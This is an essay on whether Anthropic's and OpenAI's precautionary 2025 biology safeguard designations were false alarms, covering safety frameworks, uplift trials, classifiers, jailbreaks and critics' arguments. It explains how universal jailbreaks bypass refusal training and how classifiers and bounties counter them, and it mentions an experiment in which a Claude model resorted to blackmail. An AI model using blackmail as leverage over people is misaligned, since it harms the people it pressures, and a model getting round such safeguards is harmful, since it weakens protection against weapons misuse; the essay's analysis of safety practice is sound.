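# Whether AI Safeguards Activated as a Precaution, With No Harm Observed, Show That Developers Cry Wolf

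## Capability thresholds and the safeguards they trigger

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, policies that commit them to stronger safeguards as their models gain dangerous abilities. One such company, Anthropic, released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 under stricter safeguards than it had used before, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with modest scientific training make weapons of mass destruction, especially biological ones. Another, OpenAI, took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. Neither company said it had shown that its model could give such help. Critics have since argued that the companies were crying wolf, because no attack followed.

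How fair it is to criticize developers for crying wolf depends largely on what they had committed to do in their frameworks.

### The if-then rule

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) later described its principle as "conditional, or if-then, commitments", under which the company must introduce stricter safeguards if a model passes a certain level of ability. The company hoped this would make its staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most such initiatives remain voluntary, though California, New York and the European Union have started to require leading developers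 to publish a framework.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model requires stricter safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when Opus 4 came out, staff first checked quickly whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one they had fully tested. A model met that standard if it performed as though it had been trained with four times the computing power, or if six months' worth of better techniques for getting results out of models had accumulated since the last full test. If it did, staff carried out a full assessment. They had to map the likely routes to misuse and run tests that gave strong evidence the model lacked the skills needed for it. They also had to try hard to draw out the model's best performance, using versions without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, since a determined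 attacker might get around that training. Finally, they informally forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. The chief executive and a designated officer then decided whether the model required stricter safeguards.

Under this procedure, staff had to show that a model was well below the threshold. If they could not, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". A designation, meaning a decision to treat a model as having reached a threshold, therefore need not rest on a finding that it has. Anthropic expects, according to a footnote in the policy, a long period in which models are "not demonstrably close" to the threshold but the company adopts the safeguards anyway, because it cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction. The policy's change log shows that the company began requiring an affirmative case that a model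 is far from the threshold in October 2024, seven months before Opus 4.

OpenAI's procedure leaves more to judgment than Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every model in scope goes through automated tests, for which the company has set in advance the scores that suggest a threshold may be near. Slower studies, such as probing by outside experts or laboratory work, can check those results. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Anthropic's policy specified in advance what to do when the evidence was unclear, while OpenAI leaves such cases to the group's judgment. OpenAI was therefore accurate in writing that it had "chosen to take a precautionary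 approach" with ChatGPT agent, since its framework had not settled the question beforehand.

### Two thresholds for weapons

The threshold that mattered for Opus 4 was CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic defined it as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. In an appendix, Anthropic says it compares what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they have funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise at the start.

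OpenAI's counterpart is called High capability. A model reaches this threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures that assistance against the tools available in 2021.

"Novice" is slightly misleading, because OpenAI uses it to mean "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which describes someone who has some training but lacks a weapons specialist's expertise. Both companies have higher thresholds for models that could help experts or state programmes, and neither classified its 2025 model at that level.

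Both definitions depend on what researchers call uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. If students complete a laboratory procedure in five of twenty attempts with a search engine and six of twenty with a chatbot, the uplift is one attempt in twenty, however expert the chatbot's answers look. A model may do very well on a biology exam and still give little uplift, either because textbooks would have helped as much or because people lack the laboratory skills the task requires.

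The thresholds are also easier to reach because the companies compare a new model with the world of 2021 or 2023 rather than with today's internet, and so count help that other chatbots may already provide. Anthropic uses the earlier baseline because it wants to know how much risk the current generation of models is creating altogether. It concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

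Neither company attached a number to "significantly" or "meaningful". Anthropic admitted in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and it kept a confidential list of the particular abilities that would worry it. Its two statements of CBRN-3 also differ slightly. The summary describes help to create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them, while the appendix describes help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them, which a model could satisfy by assisting with a single stage. With thresholds this vague, reasonable people can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether a model has crossed one. When Anthropic replaced the whole policy in February 2026, it wrote that its preset levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Further revisions have followed, the latest being Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4,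 which took effect in July. Its newer thresholds are CB-1, for help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2, for help with novel ones. What the company did in 2025 should still be judged by the older wording.

### What activation changes

Activation means switching on the safeguards that belong to a designation. Anthropic's stricter set of safeguards is AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Before Opus 4, all of its models ran under ASL-2, a baseline that included training them to refuse dangerous requests.

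Anthropic designed its ASL-3 safeguards around an assumption about how an attack would go. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that an amateur weapon-maker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The safeguards therefore target sustained guidance more than single facts that anyone can look up. For example, they do not aim to block the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. To get sustained guidance from a model trained to refuse, a user needs a jailbreak, a way of wording prompts that gets the model to disregard its restrictions. The most dangerous kind is a universal jailbreak, which works reliably across the questions of a whole field, so the user does not need a new jailbreak for each question.

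Anthropic guarded against this threat with classifiers, separate language models that check prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of content. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company trained them on artificial examples of three kinds of use: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that might be legitimate but are relevant to the threat. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

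Slower measures supplement the classifiers. Monitoring software reviews conversations afterwards. Outside researchers can earn between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and hired firms look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. After learning of a jailbreak, Anthropic expects to strengthen the classifiers against it within days or weeks. Anthropic can exempt vetted organisations with a legitimate need from some of the blocking.

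OpenAI built similar safeguards for ChatGPT agent. According to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company first trained the model to refuse all help with making weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on "dual-use" biology, the kind of work that serves both vaccine research and weapons. A fast classifier checks all of the agent's traffic and passes any conversation about biology to a slower model, which sorts the content by type and determines whether the user may see it. OpenAI may ban users who try to make a biological threat and, in extreme cases, notify the police. The company was also building a trusted-access programme to give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences detailed dual-use answers, but still no help with weapons.

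Both companies accept that their classifiers will stop some harmless questions. OpenAI set its system to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible and acknowledged that it would "sometimes accidentally prevent safe uses of the product". Blocking a harmless question is a mistake about one conversation, and it can happen even when the designation is correct.

The other half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines without the classifiers. Anthropic listed more than 100 security controls. One requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, because the weights of a large model make an enormous file and a thief who has to copy it slowly is easier to catch. The controls are meant to stop criminals,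 terrorists and other non-state attackers, and Anthropic did not claim that they would stop a state that had singled it out. Safeguards of this type suit only models that a company runs on its own or its partners' machines, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove whatever protections the developer has built in.

Anthropic and OpenAI still released both models, with the safeguards in place, and someone who uses them to write software or plan a holiday should notice little difference. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic reserved harsher steps, such as taking a model out of service or deleting its weights, for cases where it could provide neither the required safeguards nor an adequate stopgap, which it thought unlikely. Activation can also be reversed. Anthropic said that it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that the model was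 below the threshold. OpenAI later took the same precaution with gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model in its GPT-5 release, and again wrote that it had no definitive evidence.

### Capability, risk and harm

Fortune (2025) reported at the launch of ChatGPT agent that OpenAI had classed the model as "high risk for bio-misuse". OpenAI's term was High *capability*, but its system card made the mistake easy to make. OpenAI's framework defines the threshold by whether a model can help create a biological or chemical threat. The system card restates this as help in creating "severe biological harm", which includes the harm in the description of what the model can do.

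Capability is what a model can do when it cooperates fully with a user, so testers work with versions that do not refuse. Risk is how likely the released model is to contribute to a catastrophe, and how bad that catastrophe would be. Much of the risk depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want a weapon that could cause one, whether they can get the materials, and whether the safeguards hold. Harm is something that has happened to people. OpenAI calls harm "severe" if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

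OpenAI's framework lists capabilities and risks in separate columns. For the ability to help novices, it lists the risk that non-state terrorists will attempt biological or chemical attacks more often and more successfully, then the safeguards that should keep that risk low. OpenAI says that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability, so a highly capable model with good safeguards can pose a small risk. A model can also pose a considerable risk for years before any harm occurs, or without harm ever occurring.

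The companies claimed to know very little about the size of the risk. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that AI's ability to help individuals obtain such weapons "remains uncertain and not yet empirically established", and that no solid statistics existed for estimating it. OpenAI's framework allows for safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". The 2025 designations were guarded statements about capability that recorded what the companies could not rule out. Anyone who cites the absence of attacks to refute them has to reason back from harm to risk and from risk to capability, and account for the safeguards that were in place throughout.

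If a developer activates safeguards because it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, and no harm follows, has it raised a false alarm? Should the public therefore trust its next warning less?

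## The crying-wolf argument and who makes it

Critics accuse AI developers of crying wolf about many things, including unemployment, hacking and runaway superintelligence. They reason that if a company warned of a danger and the danger did not come, its next warning deserves less belief. Few mention the biology designations of 2025, but the same reasoning carries over to those.

### Fear as a business strategy

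In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay describing AI as "more akin to something grown than something made" and admitting that developers did not fully understand what they were growing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, replied on X. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quoted him accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he thought was hurting start-ups, and he has repeated the charge of regulatory capture since leaving the White House. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, explained that Sacks means Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that it can easily meet and its competitors cannot.

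Sacks also thinks events have proved the pessimists wrong. In August 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he argued that they had expected one leading model to start improving itself and leave every competitor behind, but that rival companies' models were instead reaching similar scores and overtaking one another with each release.

Sacks returned to the subject in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. On *All-In*, a podcast he hosts with other technology investors, he described a "proven pattern of using fear" to market new products (StationLM, *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence*, 2026). His main example was an experiment from the year before in which a Claude model resorted to blackmail. Sacks said that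 the researchers had prompted the model more than 200 times to get that result. He argued that if blackmail had been a likely outcome, people would have seen cases of it since, especially as freely available models had become just as capable, but he knew of none.

Researchers who try to provoke bad behaviour are mostly testing whether a model is capable of it. Their result can be right even if nobody ever encounters the behaviour in daily use. The crying-wolf argument depends on reading the experiment as a forecast of what ordinary users would encounter.

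Sacks nevertheless thought the Mythos warning was probably sound. Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, quoted him asking whether it was part of Anthropic's "Chicken Little routine" and deciding that it was "more on the real side". He reasoned that models that write better code will also be better at finding bugs, and then at combining several into one attack. He added on the podcast that even if the announcement was theatre, "we can't take the risk".

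That is very close to the reasoning behind a precautionary designation. Sacks was willing to accept restrictions on a model before anyone had proved to him that it was dangerous, because the consequences of wrongly ignoring the danger were too serious. Although he believed that Anthropic had exaggerated before, he judged the new warning by whether it made sense.

### The GPT-2 precedent

Chamath Palihapitiya, another of the podcast's hosts, was less generous and called the Mythos announcement "mostly theater". He compared it to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, when Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, still worked there. OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce spam and misinformation, so it published smaller versions first and held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It had released the full version by November.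 Palihapitiya said the result was "a huge nothing burger".

He also thought that Anthropic's actions did not match its claims. He said a skilled hacker could probably do the same things with the company's existing Opus model. If serious flaws were so easy to find, fixing them would take years, but Anthropic's partners had planned for about 100 days. A company that expected disaster would also have given early access to airlines and the operators of nuclear reactors, which he did not see among the partners.

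In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that several people behind the 2019 GPT-2 announcement, including Amodei and Clark, had moved to Anthropic, and he accused them of repeating the same strategy for seven years: "scare, hype, release". He wrote this in June 2026, when Anthropic released to the general public Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with added safeguards. Marcus implied that if the technology had been too dangerous in April, two months and some guardrails could hardly have made it safe.

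GPT-2 is the critics' best example because OpenAI eventually released the full model, which anyone could download and run without safeguards, so people could see what happened once the precaution ended. In November 2019, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Mythos is a weaker example because software makers had two months to repair their products and Anthropic added safeguards before the wider release. Opus 4 is weaker still because Anthropic released it with ASL-3 safeguards already running.

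Critics seldom mention that OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, like the biology designations, was a precaution taken under uncertainty. In 2019 OpenAI described the staged release as an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It did not predict a flood of misinformation. Headlines did a good deal to create the story that OpenAI had announced its model was too dangerous to release.

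### Exaggerated claims and hidden tests

In July 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) reported a milder complaint from an unnamed industry figure who had taken part in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared Mythos with other companies. He thought that some of Anthropic's public statements were exaggerated. He said that nobody could make the model hack critical systems with a single command, and that it was simply better at coding tasks than earlier models. Anthropic replied that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 of the most serious flaws in important software. Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The two sides could both be right, since a model can be excellent at finding flaws and still be unable to hack critical systems on command.

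The newspaper also reported that critics accuse Anthropic of "crying wolf time and again". It gave two examples, neither about biology. Amodei had warned that AI could halve the number of entry-level white-collar jobs, but a recent study found that companies investing in AI were taking on more staff, though the newspaper conceded that these were large companies that may have been growing anyway. He had also compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, but Chinese executives had since said that the earlier export controls helped their industry. The jobs warning is a forecast and the chip warning is a policy argument, not judgments about what a particular model can do, so even if both were mistaken, they would be weak evidence about how well Anthropic tests its models.

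The criticism closest to the biology designations comes from an anonymous biologist's guest post, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, published on the writer Cremieux's website in June 2026. The American government had just suspended foreign access to Fable 5, and the biologist feared that Anthropic's "fear-mongering" would bring similar restrictions to biology. The biologist argued that all technology can do harm as well as good and that companies generally build products to satisfy customers rather than to kill people, so anyone who wants special rules for one technology should have to show that it is unusually dangerous. The biologist also thought that abilities were growing gradually enough for governments to respond to dangers as they emerged.

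The post's strongest objection concerns Anthropic's biology tests. The company publishes descriptions of the tests and the models' results, but the biologist could not see the questions, the models' answers or how staff graded them. The biologist also did not understand why a good score on a multiple-choice virology exam should indicate a risk of biological attack. To judge the company's standards, the biologist looked through BioMysteryBench, a set of biological data problems that Anthropic lets outsiders inspect. One problem was to identify the human organ a dataset came from, but the data contained mouse genes. Another was to identify which sample a certain bacterium had contaminated, but the sample in the answer key showed no sign of it. The biologist saw little reason to trust the hidden tests if the company was this careless with a public one.

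These mistakes are only indirect evidence, because BioMysteryBench measures research skill and has nothing to do with weapons. The biologist admitted to checking it briefly and conceded that the hidden tests "could be perfectly fine". The post's sponsor, Mechanize, builds training environments for AI developers, and the biologist drew on essays by its founders. The post's separate complaint that Fable 5 refused ordinary biology questions has since lost some force. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August.

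The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already gone further than the biologist, who wanted better evidence, by complaining that no evidence could settle the matter. In June 2023 he published "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay in which he urged people to stop "freaking out" about AI (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). Andreessen asked those who feared a catastrophe what their "testable hypothesis" was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. He wrote that the only answer he ever got was that nobody could prove a catastrophe would not happen.

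Andreessen was arguing against the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, and elsewhere in the essay he agreed that AI would make it easier for criminals and terrorists to do harm. He wrote it three months before Anthropic published its first framework. Still, his questions fit the 2025 designations fairly well, because a company that says it cannot rule out a danger sounds much like someone saying that you can't prove it won't happen.

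None of these critics was discussing the 2025 designations. The biologist was writing about a model that came out a year later, and the others about hacking or AI in general. Ho and Berg (2025) did discuss the ASL-3 activation, three weeks after it happened, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They asked whether developers' tests measure a model's ability to help amateurs make biological weapons, which is a question about the quality of the evidence, not an accusation of crying wolf.

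### The argument in five premises

Someone who wants to turn the general complaint against the biology designations needs something like the following argument:

1. A designation is a warning of danger.
2. The danger did not appear.
3. A warning without the danger is a false alarm.
4. Nothing could have shown the designation wrong.
5. Repeated false alarms justify discounting later ones.

It would follow that the public should take less notice of the next designation.

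Critics have some grounds for premise 1. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, thought the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists make biological weapons. Most people would hear that as a warning. In its announcement, however, Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the new protections. How plausible premise 1 seems depends a good deal on which of these statements one has read.

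The critic cannot rely on both premise 2 and premise 4. An observation counts against a claim only if it is less likely when the claim is true than when it is false. So if a year without attacks counts against a designation, attacks must have been more likely if the designation was right. A long enough quiet period could then show the designation wrong, which would make premise 4 false. If premise 4 is true, nothing can count against the designation, including a quiet year, so premise 2 does not help the critic even if it is true.

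A dry Saturday refutes a forecaster who said it would rain, but not one who said only that rain could not be ruled out. Listeners may fairly complain that the second forecast can never be wrong, but they cannot also claim that the dry Saturday proved it wrong.

A critic might answer that developers give checkable warnings in interviews, then retreat to a careful statement that commits them to almost nothing when no harm follows. This may be the best reply for someone who wants to keep both premises, and it would be a serious complaint if the record supported it. But it still requires two arguments, because the year without observed harm is evidence against the interview warnings, and the charge that nothing could prove developers wrong applies to the careful statement.

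The "refuted" argument goes like this:

1. By designating their models, the developers warned that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
2. If the warning had been right, attacks or serious attempts would have followed by now.
3. None has followed.
4. The warning was therefore a false alarm, and developers who keep raising false alarms deserve less belief.

The "untestable" argument goes like this:

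1. The developers claimed only that they could not rule the danger out.
2. No test result and no event would have led them to admit that they were wrong.
3. A claim that nothing could count against tells the public nothing about the model.
4. The public should therefore give designations no weight, whatever happens afterwards.

The refuted argument gets stronger with each year that passes without an attack, provided that its second premise is right about how soon attacks would have come. The untestable argument is no stronger today than it would have been on the day Opus 4 came out. Premise 5 of the original argument can't support it either, because a claim that can never turn out false can't build up a record of false alarms. The two arguments also call for different remedies. If the refuted argument is right, developers should wait for stronger signs of danger before they activate safeguards.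 If the untestable argument is right, they could activate safeguards just as often but should say in advance which results would persuade them to switch them off.

Sacks's remarks about blackmail and runaway AI fit the argument that the warnings have been refuted, as do the complaints about GPT-2. Andreessen's questions fit the argument that the warnings are untestable. The biologist's position differs from both and is easier to defend, since a model may still be able to pass or fail a test that outsiders cannot inspect. Secrecy keeps the public from checking a designation, but it does not prevent the developer from finding out that the designation was wrong.

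### Motive and accuracy

Many of the critics are at least as interested in why developers issue warnings as in whether the warnings are true. Andreessen openly questioned his opponents' motives, and Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is entirely about motive. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported that in April 2026 Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that talk of danger suits people who want to keep AI in a few hands, though he allowed that there would be "legitimate safety concerns" too. Altman has a motive of his own, because he runs Anthropic's main competitor, and OpenAI also puts its models under precautionary safeguards.

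A warning can serve the interests of the person who gives it and still be correct. Companies that sell smoke detectors, for example, profit from people's fear of fire, but fire is a real danger. In *Anthropic’s new Mythos model*, Ingram imagined the boy who cried wolf also trying to sell shares in "Wolf Inc.", then reminded readers that the wolf does turn up in the fable.

The evidence about Anthropic's motives is mixed. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on years of weighing corporate claims and concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried but thought the company hypocritical for continuing to build the technology that worried them. Even Sacks said on the podcast that he was not calling the company insincere.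 Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in August 2026. Kahn reported him as saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading developers and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain size. This is a reasonable answer to the charge, but it has no bearing on whether the warnings are accurate, because sincere people with nothing to gain can still be wrong about biology.

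Motive matters most when outsiders have only the company's word to go on. If a developer would announce a danger whether or not there was one, the announcement gives people no reason to change their minds, but it doesn't show that there is no danger. The biologist's complaint about hidden tests is more damaging because people who cannot see the tests have to decide how far they trust the company that ran them. When developers publish their results, readers can judge those directly.

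## What Anthropic and OpenAI found and what they claimed

Under Premise 1 of the crying-wolf argument, a designation counts as a warning of danger. Whether that is fair depends on what the two companies had found when they made their decisions and what they then told the public. Both published detailed accounts of their biology tests when they released the models. Anthropic withheld some scores and pass marks because it considered them too sensitive, but showed its outside testers the complete assessment.

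### A plan that came before the results

Before Opus 4, Anthropic's newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. The company judged it far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to run under the baseline ASL-2 safeguards. But it had noticed some improvement on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and it expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next top model "even if we had not yet determined that they were necessary". It wanted the protections working before it might need them, and it started early because it expected to revise them several times.

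Anthropic also had a commercial reason to prepare the safeguards. If its tests had shown that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and the safeguards had not been ready, it might have had to hold the model back under its own policy. Kaplan told TIME earlier in May that the company did not want to affect its customers and was "trying to be proactively prepared".

Anthropic had planned to activate ASL-3 before it knew whether Opus 4 needed the protection. People who treat the activation as proof that the model was dangerous, or as an alarm that came to nothing, wrongly assume that Anthropic was responding to something it had discovered in the model.

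Anthropic's accounts of the decision differ slightly. Its *System Card* (2025), the report on abilities and safety tests published with Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, says that the company could not conclusively rule out ASL-3 abilities in Opus 4, and that this "led to our precautionary decision". The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic made the plan early and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer confirmed it after seeing the results. Anthropic did not say what it would have done if Opus 4 had scored far below the threshold on every test. It did say that its policy allows a higher standard than it is sure a model needs, so it could have used the ASL-3 standard anyway.

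The activation by itself is therefore weak evidence about Opus 4. The test results are much better evidence.

### The weapons-planning trial

The most direct test of uplift was a controlled trial in which people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic recruited participants through two contractors, put them in groups of eight to ten, and gave them up to two days to write a comprehensive plan. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a Claude model, with its research tools but without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the key steps.

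The control group averaged 25 per cent, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42 per cent, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent. Anthropic divided each group's score by the control group's and reported an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Sonnet 3.7's uplift had been 1.53 times under the same grading scheme.

Anthropic had worked out that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic decided that the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

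A critic could object that Anthropic set a threshold and then ignored it, even though it had already allowed for caution when choosing that threshold. The company acknowledged that a written exercise is a much weaker test than a real attempt, in which people also need materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists pick up in the lab. It still kept its thresholds about as strict as it would for a more realistic test, and then treated a score below the lower threshold as too close.

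The numbers give it a decent defence, though. The control group averaged 25 per cent, so the Opus 4 group needed 70 per cent to reach 2.8 times that score, and it averaged 63. Anthropic reported both averages as plus or minus 13 points. If that describes the uncertainty in the averages, rather than the spread of individual scores, the result is compatible with a wide range of uplifts. Varying only the control group's average, from 12 to 38 per cent, changes the ratio from more than 5 to about 1.7. Groups of this size could not reliably show whether the model's uplift was above or below 2.8.

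The trial is also less useful to either side because it could have cleared Opus 4 or left the matter open, but could not have put the model over the upper mark of 5 times the control group's score. The control group scored 25 per cent, so even a group with perfect scores would have reached only four times that. Anthropic offered an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also out of reach, because the largest possible gain over the control group was 75 points.

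A score of 63 per cent does not show how close someone was to making a weapon, because a plan can earn good marks on most steps and still contain an error that ruins the rest. Every participant had at least one critical failure, including those who used Opus 4. Participants also did not have to carry out their plans in a laboratory, which researchers only tested at scale later.

### Red-teaming and the other biology tests

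Anthropic also asked Deloitte's biosecurity specialists to red-team the models, which means posing as attackers and trying to get dangerous help. They spent three days testing versions with and without the training that makes Claude refuse. Anthropic set no pass mark and instead asked the specialists to judge whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm.

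They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. Sonnet 4 had also improved in some parts, but not enough to worry them. Both models still made critical errors that "would have prevented real-world success for many actors". "Many" leaves open the possibility that a few people would have noticed the errors and worked around them, and a safeguard has to stop those people.

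The remaining tests did not all point in the same direction.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the ability out; above 80% points to ASL-3 | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge, 33 questions | Matches or beats experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |
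| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

The virology tasks gave the strongest published grounds for concern. In these, the model worked through a long process on its own, designing a workflow and laboratory protocols. Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one task, above the upper mark, in the best of five attempts, and fell in the uncertain range on the other. The higher score counts against the claim that Anthropic had no evidence of danger.

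The results on the knowledge questions point the other way. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of the 33, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic thought the human grading was too unreliable to put much weight on. Sonnet 3.7 had already outscored the experts on the virology questions with images, so those questions could no longer separate a worrying model from a harmless one. Opus 4 also failed a test of designing DNA that would both assemble correctly and get past suppliers' screening. It is not obvious how well tests like these measure what an amateur could do, a question Ho and Berg raised in their review.

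Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. Anthropic took this seriously, though such an impression is hard for outsiders to check.

Almost all of this evidence concerns biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. It left nuclear and radiological testing to the United States' National Nuclear Security Administration, which gave it only high-level results. Anthropic does not publish those results.

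### What Anthropic ruled out

Anthropic drew firmer conclusions where it thought the evidence supported them. For Opus 4, it ruled out ASL-4, the level meant for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. A specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days trying to get help with ideas and designs for new weapons. They found some uplift in at least one place, but thought Opus 4 was about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7 without safeguards. On four of six computational biology tasks, every model scored clearly below Anthropic's threshold for concern.

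Anthropic also ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, which it released under ASL-2. This decision is easier to question. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 per cent on the two virology tasks, and Anthropic's own rule called for further evaluation of scores in that range. Anthropic had run the planning trial with an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the finished one. The company planned more testing but did not expect it to change the conclusion. It based its decision on the overall pattern of evidence, particularly the lower uplift in the planning trial and Deloitte's opinion that Sonnet 4 was much like Sonnet 3.7.

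These decisions count against the idea that Anthropic warns of danger whatever it releases. It released two models on the same day, tested both for the same abilities, and applied the stricter safeguards to only one. Anthropic may have always meant to protect only its top model, which would have partly settled the difference in advance, but it still had to conclude that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. For a company that wanted to look worried, applying the stricter safeguards to both would have been the safer choice.

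### OpenAI's forecast

OpenAI reached its first designation in biology differently, after publicly forecasting it. In April 2025 it released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI concluded in the system card that o3 did not reach High capability, but wrote that several tests put the company's models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It expected its models to cross the threshold soon.

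In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) gave the wider public its forecast that "upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels of capability". Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, told Axios that he expected some successors of o3 to reach that level. He added that OpenAI was not yet worried about AI creating completely new threats and was more concerned about people copying what experts already knew how to do.

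OpenAI admitted that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and that they could not definitively predict misuse. But it did not think it acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. This makes it hard to judge OpenAI's decision by the absence of an attack, because the company had said it would act before there was one to observe.

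The forecast looks more like an ordinary warning than the designations do, because it was a prediction about ability that could turn out wrong. OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent 29 days later. That did not prove the forecast right, because designating a model out of uncertainty does not show that it reached the threshold.

### ChatGPT agent and the undesignated o3

When it released ChatGPT agent in July, OpenAI wrote that "we do not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It based the designation on an incremental improvement over models that were already close to the threshold. The company argued that recent gains might each look minor but could together move a model past it.

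This worry is sensible, because a developer that compares each model only with the one before may never see a jump large enough to act on. Anthropic described the same problem in its own testing as a "frog-boiling effect". But the argument doesn't show which small step matters, and it would have supported a designation one model earlier or later almost as well.

In much of OpenAI's testing, ChatGPT agent scored about as well as o3, which OpenAI had left undesignated three months earlier. It did no better than earlier models on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, where even the much older GPT-4o beat the average human expert. It had the best score on finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols, but still scored below the median expert's 42 per cent. On a test of tacit knowledge, the agent scored above 63 per cent, OpenAI's benchmark for a strong PhD-level expert, but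 below the 80 per cent scored by the experts' consensus answers. OpenAI reported in August that o3 still held the top score on that test.

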